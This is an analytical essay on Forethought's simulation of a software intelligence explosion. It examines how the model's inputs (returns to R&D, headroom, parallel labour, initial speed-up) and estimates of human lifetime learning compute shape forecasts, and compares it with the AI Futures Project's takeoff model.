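Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress would double if parallel research labour doubled overnight. Its median is only 0.3, because researchers working side by side get in each other's way and experiments need compute as well as labour. When *r* is at its median of 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. When *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last.

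The rule comes from a standard model of economic growth. When software doubles, the company has twice as much AI labour, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. But further improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r). The two effects cancel when *r* is 1.

The model also lowers *r* in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, so *r* passes 1 after software has covered this share of the distance:

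share of the distance with accelerating progress = 1 − 1/(starting r)

If *r* starts at 1.2, progress accelerates over the first sixth of the distance and slows over the other five sixths. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the straight line is a very specific assumption that could be too aggressive or too conservative.

### Where the inputs come from

They ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range:

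| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Headroom is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The other three inputs are log-uniform, so the initial speed-up is as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32.

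The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once ASARA arrives, compared with 2020 to 2024. Surveys of AI researchers gave 10×, 21× and 28×, depending on how the interviewers asked the question. The growth model gives about 15×, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8, and making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5. Forethought chose a lower median of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

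The estimate of *r* takes more steps:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data on image-recognition programs | 1.4 |
| Add the value of training more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Allow for compute for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for the scale of hardware no longer growing | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The step from 3 to 1.7 uses the ratio between two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it kept the level of performance fixed. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives about 1.7. The last step uses the headroom, which makes the estimate of *r* depend on the human figure.

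Several of these adjustments are bigger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence only weakly supports an *r* above 1. Eth and Davidson's earlier paper for Forethought similarly concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it is growing. In the simulation, *r* starts above 1 in about 58% of draws.

### Three units for software progress

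The headroom, the simulation and the results use different units. Headroom is in OOMs of training efficiency. The simulation measures software in parallel labour, so an improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI. The results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, including progress from more compute.

Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of parallel labour, because an AI company can then train a more capable model with the same compute and also run a model of a given capability with less compute. Experiments with small AI systems suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

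In these units, software had recently been doubling every three months, or four times a year. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress equals eight labour doublings. "Three years of progress in one year" therefore means 24 doublings, or six years of software progress at the old rate.

Forethought counts each OOM of headroom as one year of overall progress, so an 11-OOM ceiling is 11 years of progress, or 88 labour doublings, away. Its simulation code assumes four doublings of effective compute a year, which is 16× rather than the 10× in one OOM, so the simulated ceilings are about a fifth further away than the OOM figures suggest. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

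Counting a gain in intelligence as extra copies is a bigger problem. One reader objected that a much smarter AI system might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could. Davidson agreed that most progress would probably come from smarter systems. He said he had estimated how many extra researchers a small increase in ability is worth today, and assumed that further increases would be worth as much. If the benefits of intelligence grow faster above the human range, the simulation underestimates the explosion.

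### What the simulations found

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. At 10× a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and a millionfold in six. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast.

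The three-year result depends mostly on the initial speed-up. If the pace stayed constant after ASARA arrived, a 6× speed-up would produce three years of overall progress in one. A log-uniform draw between 2 and 32 exceeds 6 about 60% of the time, which is close to the published 57%. This check is not Forethought's. The ceiling matters little here because three years of progress uses only about 3 OOMs, and every draw allows at least 6.

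Software can make ten years' worth of progress only if the ceiling is at least that far away. With headroom spread evenly from 6 to 16 OOMs, this is true in 60% of draws. Software makes that much progress within one year in 18% of all draws, or about 30% of the draws with enough headroom.

Forethought also ran a version in which AI's contribution to research builds up over five years before full automation. This version starts further from the limit on software improvement, at 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, and has a median *r* of 1.7. The chance of three years of progress happening within one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%.

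More headroom explains only part of that rise, because *r* is also higher. Davidson said in an online discussion that the main version already adjusts both inputs for progress made before ASARA, and that this version drops those adjustments. Dropping them had a larger effect than simulating the build-up. If he had kept the main version's inputs, the explosion would have been slower than in the main version.

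### Replacing the human figure

Suppose ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP to train, and possible gains beyond human learning are 4 to 10 OOMs, as before. Replacing the usual human figure with the ends of the wide range gives:

| Human figure (FLOP) | Gap to human learning (OOMs) | Total headroom (OOMs) | Draws with at least 10 OOMs | Chance of 10 years within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 1 | 5 to 11 | 17% | under 5% |
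| 1e24 | 4 | 8 to 14 | 67% | under 20% |
| 1e21 | 7 | 11 to 17 | 100% | over 30% |

Forethought did not make these forecasts. The last column is based on its draws with 10 to 16 OOMs of headroom, about 30% of which reach ten years of AI progress within one year. In the bottom row, every draw has enough headroom and most have more than Forethought's, so the chance must be at least 30%. In the top row, only one draw in six has enough headroom, and just barely, so the chance is below 0.17 × 30% ≈ 5%. The other inputs stay as published.

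The difference between 1e27 and 1e21 changes the chance of the larger explosion by a factor of at least six. It has much less effect on the chance of three years of progress within one year, because even 5 OOMs of room for improvement is enough for that.

Thirty years of AI progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, more than any estimate of human lifetime learning compute in the range allows. Forethought thinks it would require either that much room for improvement or a new way of building AI that makes it much better without much more effective compute.

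### Headroom enters the forecast twice

The table above changes only the distance to the ceiling. But Forethought also used an estimate of that distance to get the median *r*. It assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limits, and that *r*, which was 1.7, would fall in a straight line to zero. That is a drop of 0.17 per OOM. Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining was one OOM of progress every two years or so, which Forethought rounded to 3 OOMs by 2030:

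1.7 − (3 × 0.17) ≈ 1.2

Someone who changes the human figure should redo this step. With less headroom, the same 3 OOMs take up a larger share of the distance, so *r* falls further before ASARA even arrives. The following calculation, which Forethought hasn't published, uses the midpoints of the three ranges above, and also 5 OOMs, the bottom of the range for 1e27:

| Headroom (OOMs) | Recalculated r | Progress accelerates for (OOMs) | Years of progress in the first year | Same, if r stays at 1.2 |
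|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 1.24 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 14 | 1.34 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |

For instance, with 8 OOMs of headroom, *r* is 1.7 × (1 − 3/8) ≈ 1.06, and progress accelerates for 8 × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ 0.5 OOM. The last two columns come from running the doubling rule for 12 months with an initial speed-up of 8× and *p* = 0.3.

Raising headroom from 8 to 14 orders of magnitude adds one year's worth of progress to the first year if *r* stays at 1.2, and three and a half years' worth if *r* is recalculated. The estimate of human lifetime learning compute therefore affects a typical run mostly through *r*, which Forethought's simulation draws independently of headroom.

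Acceleration is still possible with only 5 OOMs of room, because the 0.68 in that row is a median. If the range for *r* still extends a factor of three either way, *r* starts above 1 in about 32% of draws with 5 OOMs, compared with 53%, 60% and 63% in the other rows.

### Ten OOMs from when?

This calculation inherits a flaw from the original, which is that it measures the room left for improvement from two different dates. The range of 6 to 16 OOMs is the room left when ASARA arrives, but the 10 OOMs used to estimate *r* are the room left several years earlier, and 3 of those are used up by 2030. If 11 OOMs remain when ASARA arrives, 14 must have remained at the earlier date. Forethought's own gradual version counts this way, since its range of 9 to 19 OOMs is the usual 6 to 16 plus 3.

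Counting consistently gives a higher *r*:

r at ASARA = 1.7 × headroom at ASARA ÷ (headroom at ASARA + 3)

| Headroom at ASARA (OOMs) | r at ASARA | Progress accelerates for (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 1.34 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 4.0 |

The human figure still matters, but less. By the original method, a median run doesn't accelerate if there are less than about 7.3 OOMs of headroom, which is close to the midpoint for a human figure of 1e27. By the consistent method, the threshold is about 4.3 OOMs. With that threshold, someone who believes 1e27 could rule out acceleration in a median run only if they also believed that software can improve very little beyond human learning.

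The 3 OOMs are a guess about how much software progress comes before full automation. If reaching ASARA takes more progress than that, *r* will be lower at that point.

### The brain's speed also affects the workforce

The brain's FLOP/s affects how many human-equivalents a company can run, as well as how far software can go and how quickly returns diminish. If a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, and each FLOP is as useful in ASARA as in a brain, chips with a total speed of 1e21 FLOP/s can run a million human-equivalents. If a brain performs fewer FLOP/s, the same chips can run more.

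With *p* at 0.3, ten times as many parallel workers double the pace of progress, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2. Starting from Forethought's median speed-up of 8×, Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain gives:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Human figure (FLOP) | Midpoint of headroom (OOMs) | Human-equivalents | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 13 | 100 million | 32× |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 11 | 1 million | 8× |
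| 1e17 | 1e26 | 9 | 10,000 | 2× |

These speed-ups are not Forethought's, but they cover its whole range of 2× to 32×. On this view, the brain's rate affects how fast the explosion starts more than how far it can go.

It also means that draws with a lot of headroom should tend to have a large initial speed-up. The simulation samples the two independently, which makes extreme combinations too rare. Suppose for simplicity that the pace stays constant after ASARA arrives. Making ten years of progress in one year then requires a speed-up of at least 20×, which 17% of draws have, and at least 10 OOMs of headroom, which 60% have. With independent sampling, 10% of draws meet both conditions. If the largest speed-ups always came with the most headroom, the share would be 17%.

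Forethought does discuss one case of independent sampling, for *r* and *p*. One might expect these to move together because they depend on the same underlying quantities. Davidson and Houlden argue that their best evidence is about *r* directly, so a different guess about *p* shouldn't change their estimate of *r*. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating *r* and headroom as independent, because they used one to estimate the other.

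There is a way to avoid the correlation between headroom and speed-up. ASARA by definition supplies about a million human-equivalents at a company with 1,000 researchers, so one can hold that number fixed and let the chips vary instead. If brains run at 1e14 FLOP/s, the company then needs only 1e20 FLOP/s to run ASARA. Suppose it also trains ASARA on those chips, for the same 1e7 seconds as before. Training then takes 1e27 FLOP, the human figure is 1e23, and the gap is still 4 OOMs. The brain's rate cancels out:

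gap = (human-equivalents × brain's rate × training time) ÷ (brain's rate × learning time)

gap = 1,000,000 × 1e7 ÷ 1e9 = 10,000

This makes the huge uncertainty about the brain irrelevant only if a company gets ASARA as soon as it has enough chips to match a million brains. A company that had the chips but not the software would have to wait, and would probably use more training compute. The cancellation does show that a forecaster who changes the brain's rate also has to change the number of workers, the training run, or the assumption that a FLOP in ASARA is worth a FLOP in a brain.

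### Is the range for headroom too narrow?

Several readers thought the upper limit on gains beyond human learning was too low. One of them, who had corrected the total for these gains to 14 OOMs, didn't think even that was especially high as a limit for arbitrarily advanced technology. In response, Davidson reran the simulation with the upper limit raised from 10 to 16 OOMs, which he thought was too high but reasonable to use. The chance of three years of AI progress within one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from roughly zero to 10%.

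This fits the earlier estimates. With headroom from 6 to 22 OOMs, 75% of draws have at least 10 OOMs, and 30% of those would be about 23% of all draws. The actual result should be somewhat higher, since many of those draws have far more headroom than required.

Davidson also made a comparison with hardware, estimating that the brain performs about 5e13 FLOP per joule and that Landauer's principle allows about 3e19. That leaves room for around 6 OOMs of improvement over the brain, less than half of 14 OOMs. The comparison is only a loose guide, because hardware efficiency and learning efficiency have different limits, and reversible computing could exceed Landauer's limit.

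Another critic objected mainly to using the range in a formal model. The critic argued that a 40-page paper with equations and random sampling could make readers think it has strong evidence about the size of the explosion, when the input that largely determines that size is guesswork. Davidson partly agreed, so he removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be, and added warnings about the headroom estimate. But he argued that the model is simple enough for anyone to see how each input affects the result, and that its wide spread of outcomes reflects real ignorance. He also thought that a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the headroom estimate.

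He said the paper does have some evidence about the size of an explosion. He noted that *r* may already be below 1, in which case progress slows from the start however distant the ceiling is. He also pointed out that 10 OOMs is more than the total efficiency gain in many technologies so far, so *r* could easily fall below 1 along the way. These are good reasons to expect that many explosions would stop early, but they are much weaker evidence about how far the others could go, which are the cases where the headroom matters.

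A reader raised the opposite objection, that the simulation is too cautious because a real company would keep adding chips during the explosion. Davidson estimated that tripling training compute would roughly double the pace of progress, or perhaps triple it if the company also used the extra chips to run more AI researchers. He expected this to bring the same progress sooner without adding much to the total, because progress slows fairly quickly once *r* is below 1.

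### Ceilings in other models

Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM) of algorithmic progress. In Forethought's model, a median run with 9 OOMs of headroom accelerates for about one OOM, using the original method for *r*. But an explosion can end early even when software is far from its limit, so their doubts don't depend on a high estimate of human lifetime learning compute.

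The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model that makes little use of a ceiling. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record, but the group thinks AI's benchmark results are now better evidence of how much effective compute is needed. The model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. After AI has automated coding, the main driver in the model is research taste.

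The model includes limits to intelligence, which slow progress somewhat. But its developers say these limits usually make little difference to how long it takes to reach superintelligence, and they ignore them when working out whether progress would accelerate. This is partly because they define superintelligence as a fixed level of ability, which is exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. Forethought instead asks how much progress fits into a year, and the position of the limits can be decisive for that.

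Their model replaces *r* with a comparison of how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast ideas become harder to find. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

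The human figure plays no part in the later changes to this forecast either:

- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates for automated coding forward, mostly because of new data on task lengths. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers.
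- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They now expect AI that surpasses the best human researchers at some point in 2027.

The second of these updates also began to simulate the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast explosions less likely. Forethought had tried something similar in 2025, and its results changed by no more than two percentage points. It assumed that each time software progress doubled in speed, the company would use one doubling of software to halve the length of its training runs. If companies can't shorten training that easily, Forethought's fastest simulations are too fast, regardless of the figure used for human lifetime learning compute.

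The AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't rely on an estimate of human lifetime learning compute, but it isn't much more certain as a result. In its model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and the group has had little direct evidence on that. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast, trusts the model less about the speed of an explosion than about when AI will automate coding.

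Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* use estimates based on the brain to predict how much effective compute human-level AI needs. A lower estimate of the brain's computation therefore makes an explosion start earlier in those models, whereas in Forethought's model it raises the limit on how far software can improve.
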